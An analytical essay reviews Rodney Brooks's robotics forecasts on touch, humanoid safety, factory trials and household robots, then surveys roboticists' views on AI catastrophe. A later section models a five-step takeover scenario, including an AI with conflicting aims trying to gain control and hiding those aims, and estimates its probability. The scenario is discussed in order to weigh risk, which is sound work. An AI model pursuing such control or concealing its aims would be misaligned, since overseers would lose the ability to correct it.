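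The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changing pressure, and the area each one covers ranges from a tiny spot to a wide patch. Biologists have now found 15 families of neurons involved in touch. One kind of nerve ending detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip in time. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

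The woman who struggled to light a match with numbed fingers had learned to do it with feeling in them, so her difficulty does not prove that a machine must learn the same way. One of Brooks's readers mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a nursing ward requires. He gave the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel, where a camera outside the bag cannot help. Another reader thought that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not dispute this, since he was arguing against the belief that ordinary cameras would be enough.

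### Why video may be the wrong data

Figure announced in September 2025 that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had recently started using a similar method, in which workers wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. Both companies hoped to repeat the success of *end-to-end learning*, in which engineers give a neural network many examples of inputs and correct outputs and let it learn the steps in between.

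Brooks argues that this method has never worked on raw data alone. In speech recognition, which came first, engineers cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands before the network received it, using techniques they had developed to send intelligible speech down telephone lines. Image recognition relied on a network design that copied part of the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text that another program has split up using a vocabulary of about 50,000 common words and word fragments. In each case people already knew how to record the signal, store it and play it back to someone else, so they knew which parts mattered, but nobody has a comparable technology for touch.

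Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching the wrong thing. Most of them train a *policy*, a rule that takes the current sensor readings and returns the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust each one. In January 2026 he said he was confident, "at least for the next ten years", that the companies had both the wrong data and the wrong thing to learn. He was less sure of a third argument, that learning might not be the right approach at all.

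Brooks describes a device for collecting touch data from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which fixes a robot hand to a glove about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the force in the robot's joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. Brooks says the device is a long way from capturing what a person feels, but an improvement on video.

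Brooks's argument about speech, images and text is weaker than his argument about touch. Since about 2020, many image systems have used transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of vision than the networks Brooks describes but work at least as well when trained on enough examples. A reader also reminded him that sceptics used to say a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text. Brooks acknowledges in the same essay that language models work without the experience of the world that everyone had thought necessary.

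Text has an advantage over video, however, because writers include what readers need to follow them, while someone folding a towel on camera isn't trying to show how hard they are pinching it. A viewer can still see some of that force when a person squeezes a sponge, because the sponge flattens, but almost none when they grip a glass jar.

### Why a falling robot is dangerous

The essay's second argument is that the legs of today's humanoids make them dangerous when they fall. People walk with springy legs, storing energy in the Achilles tendon and reusing it at the next step. Today's humanoids are mostly stiff. When they start to tip, powerful motors push hard against the ground to right them, using a version of a balancing method that is more than 50 years old. If the push works, the robot sheds the extra energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls anyway, that energy goes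 into its legs, and a fast-moving metal limb hits whatever is nearby.

Brooks has stood next to half-sized humanoids, which feel safe at that distance, but he warns that the danger grows much faster than the height. If engineers enlarge a robot by a factor *s* in every direction, its mass grows by *s*³, and Brooks reasons that its motors must then supply *s*³ times as much energy for the same acceleration. A robot 50 per cent taller needs 1.5³ = 3.375 times as much, and one twice as tall needs 2³ = 8 times as much. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only as *s*², so the larger robot also needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

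His figures are probably too low, because *s*³ is the growth in force. Energy is force multiplied by distance, and the limbs of a larger robot also travel further, so the energy grows by about *s*⁴. That makes it five times as much for the robot that is 50 per cent taller and 16 times as much for the one that is twice as tall. The same is true of a robot that loses power and topples over, since it is heavier and also falls from a greater height. (In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the danger grows roughly as the cube of a robot's *weight*. His own argument supports the cube of its height.)

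Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He says he was once much too close to Digit, a walking robot from the American company Agility Robotics, when it fell. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but this makes matters worse with a balancing robot, which may fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks's former company had a similar problem with robot arms that could drop on someone, and solved it with a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a brake. He says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for robots that fall over.

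Many manufacturers have started to build lighter humanoids, and Brooks thinks they have reached the same conclusion he did. But a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who is about to fall.

A commenter who appeared to write for Agility replied to Brooks under the essay that factories already keep ordinary industrial robots apart from workers and can do the same with humanoids for now. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. That would be about September 2027, more than eight years before Brooks's own forecast runs out. Brooks told the commenter not to hold their breath.

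### Suction grippers

Brooks thinks some robot hands have improved a good deal since 2018, but they look nothing like human ones. One example is the suction gripper, which holds an object by sucking air out from under one or more soft plastic cups. The cups bend to fit unfamiliar surfaces and let the object twist and rock slightly without coming loose. The robot only has to choose where to place the cups and from which direction. Companies that ship goods have helped by choosing plastic bags that the suction won't tear.

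Suction grippers now pick packages out of jumbled piles much better than any hand with fingers, though they still need a fairly flat area to hold. Brooks accepts that a robot with such a gripper does not need fine control of forces, so cameras may be enough to train it. He expects other special designs, perhaps for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. He would most like to see a machine that could safely lift a frail person while one human carer looked on.

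Brooks also expects wheels to replace legs, some robots to have one arm or three, and many to have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, while companies still call them all humanoid. If he is right, forecasts about humanoids will be hard to judge in the 2030s. Wheeled robots with two-fingered grippers might be working in thousands of factories, and both Brooks and the companies he criticises could claim to have predicted it.

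### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg agrees with Brooks that robots lack the right data, and has estimated how much is missing. Internet text and images were enough to train today's large models, and he accepts that more data will eventually produce general-purpose robots too. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), his editorial in *Science Robotics*, asks when that will happen.

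He starts by estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the training data of a large model that handles text and images. (Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time.) Robots need a different kind of data, in which each moment of video comes with the commands that moved the motors. The largest such collection anyone had reported held about one year's worth, and many people and robots working together had gathered it in a little under a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 100,000 years.

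Goldberg does not expect the rate to stay the same, and a rising rate would greatly shorten the time needed. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would reach that total in ten years. The recordings would also have to be varied, because a welding robot that repeats one movement all day adds almost nothing after the first hour.

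Companies collect most robot data by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example to fold the same towel again and again. Goldberg finds problems with two cheaper sources, simulation and YouTube videos. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre in the simulated contact can make a real robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat images.

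Goldberg recommends combining machine learning with older engineering methods to get robots into narrow jobs now, and letting them gather data as they work. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he is recommending his own company's strategy.

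The comparison between robot data and internet data may exaggerate the gap. Most of the new robot systems are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on internet data, which can recognize a towel, for example, and needs robot data mainly to learn movements. Since Goldberg wrote, companies have reported several experiments on how much this helps.

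### The robot Olympics

Brooks's essay praised 15 tasks that Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, had proposed for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson organised the tasks into events with bronze, silver and gold medals. They included opening a door with a round knob, washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich, and hanging up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. To win gold in using tools, the robot had to pick out and use a key from a ring that someone had dropped into its hand. Brooks wrote that any eight-year-old could do all 15 tasks.

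Holson expected the challenges to last for years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, from every medal class. The company reported the results in December 2025 and said it had only fine-tuned its latest general model, which means giving the model some further training for the challenge tasks.

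Holson had chosen the tasks because he thought current methods could not do them. He thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed a sense of force, and that turning a sock the right way out needed many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reproduces his reaction, in which he said that he had been wrong on all counts and that the company had solved the tasks "with pure vision and pincer grippers".

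This is the strongest evidence so far against Brooks's argument about touch. When a reader of the essay suggested that slow robots might still be useful, Brooks had replied that speed was not the point, because the current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." A robot without touch learned most of the 15 tasks he had cited in about three months.

The result weakens his argument about video less. Fine-tuning adds to what a model has already learned, and people usually teach such models by operating the robots, which records the motor commands missing from film of human hands. Success at a challenge also doesn't show how often the robot would succeed on another day with a different pan, and nobody asked it to find something by feel inside a bag.

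The evidence on whether robots can learn from people comes from companies that have bet on the approach. Physical Intelligence reported the same month, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs*, that as models grew larger they became able to apply what they learned from videos of people to robot tasks. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes the results Figure published on 17 September 2026 for Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoids. Figure sent its robots into 30 homes where they had never trained, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. The robots succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for an otherwise identical version that had not learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

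Figure reported these results itself and chose the homes and tasks. The comparison is still informative because both versions faced the same ones. If the dataset consists mainly of the first-person video that Figure said it would use, training on recordings of people took the robot from almost always failing to succeeding 56 per cent of the time. Brooks had predicted that such data would not lead to human dexterity, and this result is compatible with that. It is much harder to reconcile with his comment that video-based training was "probably dumb".

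### Humanoids in factories

In January 2026 Brooks listed 12 objections to the claims of humanoid companies. The first, that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work, was already too strong. In 2025 a Figure robot spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, positioning sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

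Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot in BMW's pilot repeated a single operation throughout, in a space BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it switched between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected. BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions, as Brooks would have advised.

Other trials followed, mostly in China. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the bearing maker ZhaoFeng used 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts. Xiaomi tested a humanoid in its car factory, according to Astera's *Робот Xiaomi отработал полную восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе*. Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica* describes a trial in Spain, where the French car-parts supplier Novares tested a humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test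 on the factory floor* (2026) covers two more Chinese firms, PIABOT and the sewing-robot maker Aitu. The figures below are the companies' own, and some of the times per piece are calculated from them by division.

| Robot and task | Time worked | Reported result | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW, positioning metal parts | About 1,250 hours | More than 90,000 parts | About 50 seconds |
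| Leju at ZhaoFeng, loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours in a year | More than 98% success | 35 to 40 seconds |
| Xiaomi, fitting self-tapping nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% success on both sides at once | 76 seconds |
| Unitree at Novares, a single task | 1 hour | 200 cycles | 18 seconds |
| PIABOT at an electronics maker | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks without an error | About 13 seconds |
| Aitu, separating pieces of fabric | Not stated | 97% success | Not stated |

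At a 98 per cent success rate, a Leju robot that works without a break completes almost 100 cycles an hour and fails about twice an hour. Somebody has to deal with about 15 failures per shift. PIABOT's perfect run of 2,283 tasks is more impressive, but a robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average would have about a 10 per cent chance of matching it. A single day's run therefore cannot establish the four to six nines (99.99 to 99.9999 per cent reliability) that Brooks considers necessary for real work.

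The robots' working hours are low too. ZhaoFeng's 1,000 hours must be the total for all its robots, because a single robot could produce the 60,000 parts in that time. Spread over 15 machines, that is less than 70 hours each in a year. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, one of the stationary humanoids that his company Rethink Robotics sold to factories, which was retired in Oregon in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation. Sawyer did not have to walk or balance, which makes a long working life much easier to achieve.

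Robots vary widely in speed. The robots at ZhaoFeng take more than twice as long to load a part as a skilled worker, who needs about 15 seconds. But Xinhua also reports that PIABOT's robot cut the time for tapping holes in seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Training may also be getting quicker. Leju's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold ZhaoFeng's parts steadily, while the robot at Novares learned its task in 11 minutes from 12 demonstrations.

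Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, was more than ten years away. Of his robot forecasts, this one looks the most likely to be proved wrong. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. Renault plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. But Centrum.cz found that nobody had publicly documented a financial return from a humanoid on a factory line, and Aitu's general manager says that his robots cannot run a whole production flow without people. Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work, since a buyer may want a robot for research or for show.

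If one of these factories publishes convincing accounts before 2035, Brooks will have been wrong by years. He said "even with minimal dexterity", which would weaken the reply that a machine doing one job at one station has almost none.

### Household robots and their remote operators

The home prediction has three dates, and the first has passed. Brooks found no demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could cope with a cluttered house and even a single step. He said that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner navigate impressively but cannot climb steps. He did not count small four-legged robots, because they flail their legs too fast to be safe near children and cannot do anything useful once they arrive.

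By July 2026 Brooks thought his product dates, 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" of being too early. He wrote that humanoid companies film their household videos on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Two months later Figure reported its trials in 30 homes, but they tested chores rather than stairs, so they do not quite meet his description. Xiaomi says a robot in its staff apartments can carry out more than 50 actions in a row across three rooms, for over half an hour, but a company's own apartments are not "just about any US home". Even if one of these results counted as the laboratory demonstration, it would fit his forecast, because 2026 was the earliest year he allowed.

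The product date is in more danger than he suggested, though the risk is that a product arrives early rather than late. The company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says that US deliveries will start in 2026. NEO would be an expensive product on sale four years before Brooks thought possible, but it may not be able to move around almost any home, which his prediction also requires. 1X promises only basic autonomy at first, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

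Remote help was one of Brooks's 12 objections. He wrote that every company planning to put humanoids in homes intended to have people operate them remotely, and that the robots shown to visitors were remotely operated even when those in the videos were not. Whether such a machine is really a household robot depends on how much of the work the remote person does. It is one if an expert takes over for five minutes a week, but if the expert folds all the laundry, the owner has in effect hired a cleaner who works through clumsy robot hands and can see into the bedroom.

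If NEO or a rival becomes common before 2030, Brooks will face the same question that Waymo's taxis raised, whether a machine that gets help from remote operators counts. His prediction specifies only "a robot that can navigate around just about any US home" and doesn't mention them, so he would do well to say beforehand whether they are allowed.

The figures so far support Brooks's doubts. One humanoid company's chief executive has said that humanoids will be in 10 per cent of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than 200 times the number that all Chinese makers together expect to ship in 2026. A robot that finishes 56 per cent of its chores will complete three in a row only about one time in six. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted heads of humanoid companies who thought the field had been overhyped, one of whom compared today's robots to the Newton,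 Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

### Whether the two early marks were safe

When Brooks marked two of his 2028 predictions in July 2026, he was betting that nothing would change in 18 months. His bet on care for the elderly was very safe. That prediction requires a robot in use that gives several kinds of physical help, and Brooks knew of no machine that could reliably give even one. A few laboratories, especially in countries with many old people, have shown robots that manage a single task. A review of 41 studies of robots in later life, cited by Market Business News, found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety and usability. Since a mistake could break someone's hip, a company with a working machine today would still need most of the remaining time to test it.

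The delivery prediction was slightly riskier, because a small pilot might start an argument about whether the robots were "deployed". Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration. He says the food-delivery robots on some pavements need at least three people for each order: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to step in remotely. In 2019 an American carmaker and a humanoid company released a film of a robot getting out of a van and carrying a package up three steps. He thinks the industry is not much closer to doing that in practice. The trials of 2026 took place indoors, in factories and homes, so they did not test robots on unfamiliar front steps in the rain. The prediction also requires the robot to leave the package inside the door, so the resident would have to let it in.

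Both marks are likely to stand. Neither is much evidence that he can predict when such robots will arrive, and Brooks now thinks both kinds are much further off than 2028. He had hoped research funders would notice how few carers there would be for people now aged 40 to 65, and would pay for the basic research. They did not, which is partly why the prediction held.

### The forecasts that remain

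Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. Recent results make the 2040 limit look more doubtful than the 2030 one. If robots can turn socks the right way out with pincers, fewer customers will pay for fingers. Brooks's own enthusiasm for special-purpose grippers also suggests that demand for fingers could be limited. Dexterous hands might therefore not be generally available by 2040, because robots had learned to work without them.

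In his newer forecast, which runs to 2036, Brooks says most robots' hands will probably still be "pathetic" beside human ones for several years. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too unsafe to be near people, with an exception for "new types of mechanical systems". If an Agility robot walks among warehouse workers in 2027 and nobody gets hurt, he could say that its springs or brakes were such a system. A safety certificate from an outside body would be a better test than anyone's opinion of the machine, and Brooks has said he doesn't expect regulators to grant one for today's designs.

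The robot dog only has to *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. Brooks said in 2018 that many people mistakenly thought such robots already existed. A four-legged robot with a language model could follow its owner around, remember their habits and answer when they spoke, and some owners would surely say it seemed faithful. Of the open predictions about robots, this is the one that software could most easily prove wrong, long before 2048. The last row is about a robot with a "real idea" of human existence, like a six-year-old's understanding of people, and Brooks has not proposed a way to tell whether a robot has one.

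## Other roboticists on AI catastrophe

Brooks is the best-known sceptic among roboticists, but his profession is divided. Hans Moravec, like Brooks, thought that seeing and moving were harder for machines than arithmetic, an idea now called Moravec's paradox. He still forecast that machines would overtake humanity within a lifetime, and he looked forward to it. Alan Winfield, Ken Goldberg and Noel Sharkey all think the fear of a takeover is misplaced, though for different reasons. At least one head of a robotics laboratory has signed a public warning about extinction.

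### Moravec's machine successors

Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would equal people within forty years, according to the publisher's description. In passages from the book collected at organism.earth, he describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not regard this as a disaster. He thought the machines would be humanity's descendants and that people might move their minds into machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered the book dangerous.

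Moravec wanted machines to succeed humanity, but most people presumably do not, so his forecast amounts to an AI takeover that he would welcome. In his account, cultural change displaces people, as newer ways of living have displaced older ones, and this does not depend on a machine having badly chosen goals.

He based his dates on computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) begins with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and movements at a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if the rest of it works in a similar way, matching it takes 100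 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. The check is weak, because nobody had measured that efficiency and a very different fraction might have seemed just as plausible.

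The estimate can be badly wrong without moving the date very far. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, cites a figure of about 10¹⁸ operations a second for simulating the brain's individual neurons as they fire. That is 10,000 times Moravec's number, but only about 13 doublings away. The date moves by 13 years if computers double in power every year, and by 27 if they take two years.

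Moravec did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He cared about when a computer costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough, which he expected before 2030. He attributed the slow progress of early AI to researchers' use of slow computers. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and most AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. He wrote that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at his dates and preferred "a few centuries", as Brooks would in 2014.

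Hans Moravec compared progress in computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

| Forecast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1988: human-level AI by 2010 | Failed |
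| 1988: machines equal people within forty years, by 2028 | Open, but very unlikely for robots |
| 1998: 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | Roughly met by the fastest graphics cards |
| 1998: machines match people at movement, handling and social skills by about 2048 | Open |
| 2009: robot intelligence passes ours "well before 2050" | Open |

The first two dates probably refer to different machines. In 1998 Moravec again expected supercomputers to be powerful enough in about a decade, and cheap computers only in the 2020s. The third forecast has done well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in 2025 at about $2,000, performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is 100 million MIPS if each operation counts as an instruction, although a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. By 2009 he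 had become more cautious, writing that prices were falling more slowly and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, but Grace found no evidence of the slowdown.

Moravec got the processing power almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* summarises how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the 2010 date to argue against newer forecasts that follow the same method.

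The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between computing power and progress in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The industry has since moved some way in that direction, though it has not fired the other researchers. A handful of companies own most of the largest computers for AI and produce the most capable models.

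Some of Moravec's other ideas have held up well. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision, and their makers to copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies now train and distribute language models in much this way. He also thought that programs would begin to learn well once they had enough computing power. Brooks's history of neural networks fits that, since most of the basic ideas were decades old when they began to work. Progress has been uneven, however. Moravec put social interaction among the last abilities machines would master, but chatbots could hold a conversation years before robots could reliably fold a towel.

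### Winfield: marble without a cathedral

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, argued that computing power alone would not make robots smarter than humans. His 2014 Robohub article, *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*, responded to Ray Kurzweil's prediction of that date, which newspapers had just reported. Winfield compared computing power to marble. Building a cathedral takes a great deal of marble, but it also takes a design and the skill to carry it out.

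Winfield thought that nobody had a design for a machine with human intelligence. There are several kinds of human intelligence, including the ability to guess what other people believe and feel, and they depend on having a body. Engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, and Winfield wrote that none of their methods suited the job. They also did not know how to make a machine learn something and then apply it to a completely different problem.

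He argued that even a robot with the right potential might not have time to develop it, because children need years of growth and teaching to become capable adults. Moravec had already answered this in 1998. Each animal must learn for itself, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into others. Only the first robot needs a long period of learning, and developers can shorten that by training it on many computers at once.

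Winfield's forecast will probably hold for robots, because they still have poor hands and don't understand unfamiliar homes well. But his reasons have weakened, since language models apply what they learn in one subject to many others, and their developers didn't first have to work out how to design a body. He was right that computing power alone would not be enough, because the developers needed new model designs as well as more chips.

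Winfield spoke about catastrophe more directly at a British Academy debate three years later, where he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy". Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) reproduces his statement. He had been answering such fears since 2009, when a newspaper reporter phoned him about a meeting on robot ethics. The two agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made a dull story, but the paper ran it under the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots".

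Winfield said robots needed ordinary safety engineering of the kind that goes into washing machines and aircraft. He helped draft BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, published in April 2016, that he believed was the first of its kind. According to *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, it covers 20 hazards, including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of jobs, and gives advice on reducing each one and checking that the remedy has worked. He also wanted an independent body to investigate driverless car accidents, as one does for aircraft.

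He led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE that bears on the danger he dismisses. It starts from the principle that people should always be able to find out why a robot or an AI system made a particular decision. If developers could do this reliably with a very capable system, they would have a good chance of noticing if it was hiding its aims. They cannot do it for today's language models, which is one reason other researchers are afraid.

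In 2017 Winfield answered "No" to the debate's question of whether AI threatens society. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asking companies to suspend the training of powerful AI systems. He explained why in UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*. He was very worried about fake text, audio and video, citing criminals who had used a cloned voice to persuade a family that they had kidnapped its daughter. He wanted a watermark on everything AI generates. He was still not worried that the systems were becoming more intelligent than people, because he thought they did not understand anything they produced.

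So his signature shows that someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want companies to stop. It does not mean he has come to fear a takeover. Brooks, by contrast, opposed precautions against powerful AI in 2017. Winfield was still working on ethics and transparency standards in March 2026, when he discussed them on a Robohub (2026) podcast.

### A chain of conditions

"Fantasy" is a judgement without a number. One way for a sceptic to support it is to split the takeover story into steps that must all happen. Suppose there are five:

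1. Engineers build a general AI.
2. It becomes much better than people at planning and persuasion.
3. It has aims that conflict with theirs.
4. It acts on those aims by trying to gain control.
5. People fail to stop it.

If the five steps are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 30 per cent a step it is about 0.2 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is one in 100,000. Someone can therefore think each step fairly likely and still think the whole story improbable.

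Multiplying like this is correct only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful. In a world that is careless about AI, companies race each other, skip tests and ignore warnings, which makes several steps more likely together. Suppose a careless world and a careful one are equally likely, and each step has a 90 per cent chance in the first and a 10 per cent chance in the second. Each step's overall chance is still 50 per cent, but the chance of all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2, or about 30 per cent.

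| Chance of each step in a careless world | Chance in a careful world | Overall chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 29.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

One step can also make a later one less likely. A machine that tries to gain control may reveal what it is doing, which is what Brooks expects when he says that annoying machines will come before murderous ones. Suppose that each of the first four steps has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it. If a visible attempt cuts the chance that people fail to stop the machine from 50 per cent to 10, the chance of all five steps happening falls from about 3 per cent to about 0.6.

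The safe method is to estimate how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have happened*, and multiply those figures. At the last step, people may be much less likely to stop a machine that already plans better than they do and is trying to gain control than they would be to switch off an ordinary faulty program. Anyone who gives each step a middling chance out of habit can make the total as small as they like by splitting the story into more steps. The chain also describes only one route, and the chances of other routes to the same outcome have to be added.

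### Goldberg's multiplicity

Ken Goldberg, whose estimate of how much data robots lack supports Brooks's view of robot hands, said in 2015 that it was time to forget the Singularity and the threat of AI taking over the world. He said this in a World Economic Forum video, *Why we don’t need to fear intelligent robots*, and proposed "multiplicity" instead, meaning diverse groups of people and machines that solve problems together.

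In his essay *Multiplicity*, Goldberg describes the idea of a Singularity as a symptom of political and social polarisation, because it assumes a new form of intelligence that is separate from human intelligence and superior to it. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, that AI is only one of them, and that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. He said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Can Amplify Human Competencies* that AI already works like this to some extent.

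This is a fair description of how many people work with AI in 2026, but multiplicity is more a recommendation than a forecast. It gives no reason to think the partnership would last once the machines were better at every part of the work. In chess, a person working with a program was for some years stronger than the program alone, but programs have since improved so much that the person rarely adds anything.

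Goldberg's knowledge of robots gives him a second reason for doubt. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and takes AI risk seriously, he explained why machines learn language much more easily than they learn to handle objects. According to the programme's introduction, he puts little weight on AI causing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The shortage of robot data is weaker evidence against such an explosion, because improving AI takes little physical work.

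### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

One of them was Scott Niekum, according to Michigan Public (2023). He runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst called SCALAR, which stands for Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics. His work includes making sure that machines learn the aims people intend, so Brooks's complaint that the worriers have never worked on AI does not apply to him. However, the statement gives no probability or date and does not describe how extinction would happen, so someone could sign it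 and still agree with Brooks about robot hands.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the dangers AI does pose on people who believe the hype. Police forces, courts, employers and airports already use systems that researchers have shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced against women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Sharkey wants governments to regulate AI urgently, and thinks looking for risks that might never exist distracts them from doing so.

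The harms he lists are real, but they do not show that larger ones are impossible. The point about distraction would be strong if rules against both kinds of harm competed for the same government time and money, but the rules may sometimes overlap. For example, a law requiring companies to test a system before selling it could catch both a biased recruitment program and a model that breaks into other people's computers. Sharkey's claim that there is no evidence has also been harder to defend since the break-ins of 2026, though they fell far short of an existential threat.

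Oscar Mendez Maldonado, who lectures on robotics and AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the statement mainly concerned the harm people could do to one another with AI, such as using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons or robot navigation to aim weapons. The 22-word statement mentions neither misuse nor a takeover, so readers could take it as a warning about either. That helps explain how so many people could sign it, and it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many experts fear that machines will take control.

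### Surveys of the profession

The opinions of individual roboticists don't show what most of their colleagues think. In early 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, asked three groups when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) reports answers from 101 roboticists, 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, and 548 readers of an article on a news website. The table gives each group's median answer.

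| Chance that machines have reached this level | Roboticists | AI researchers | Website readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

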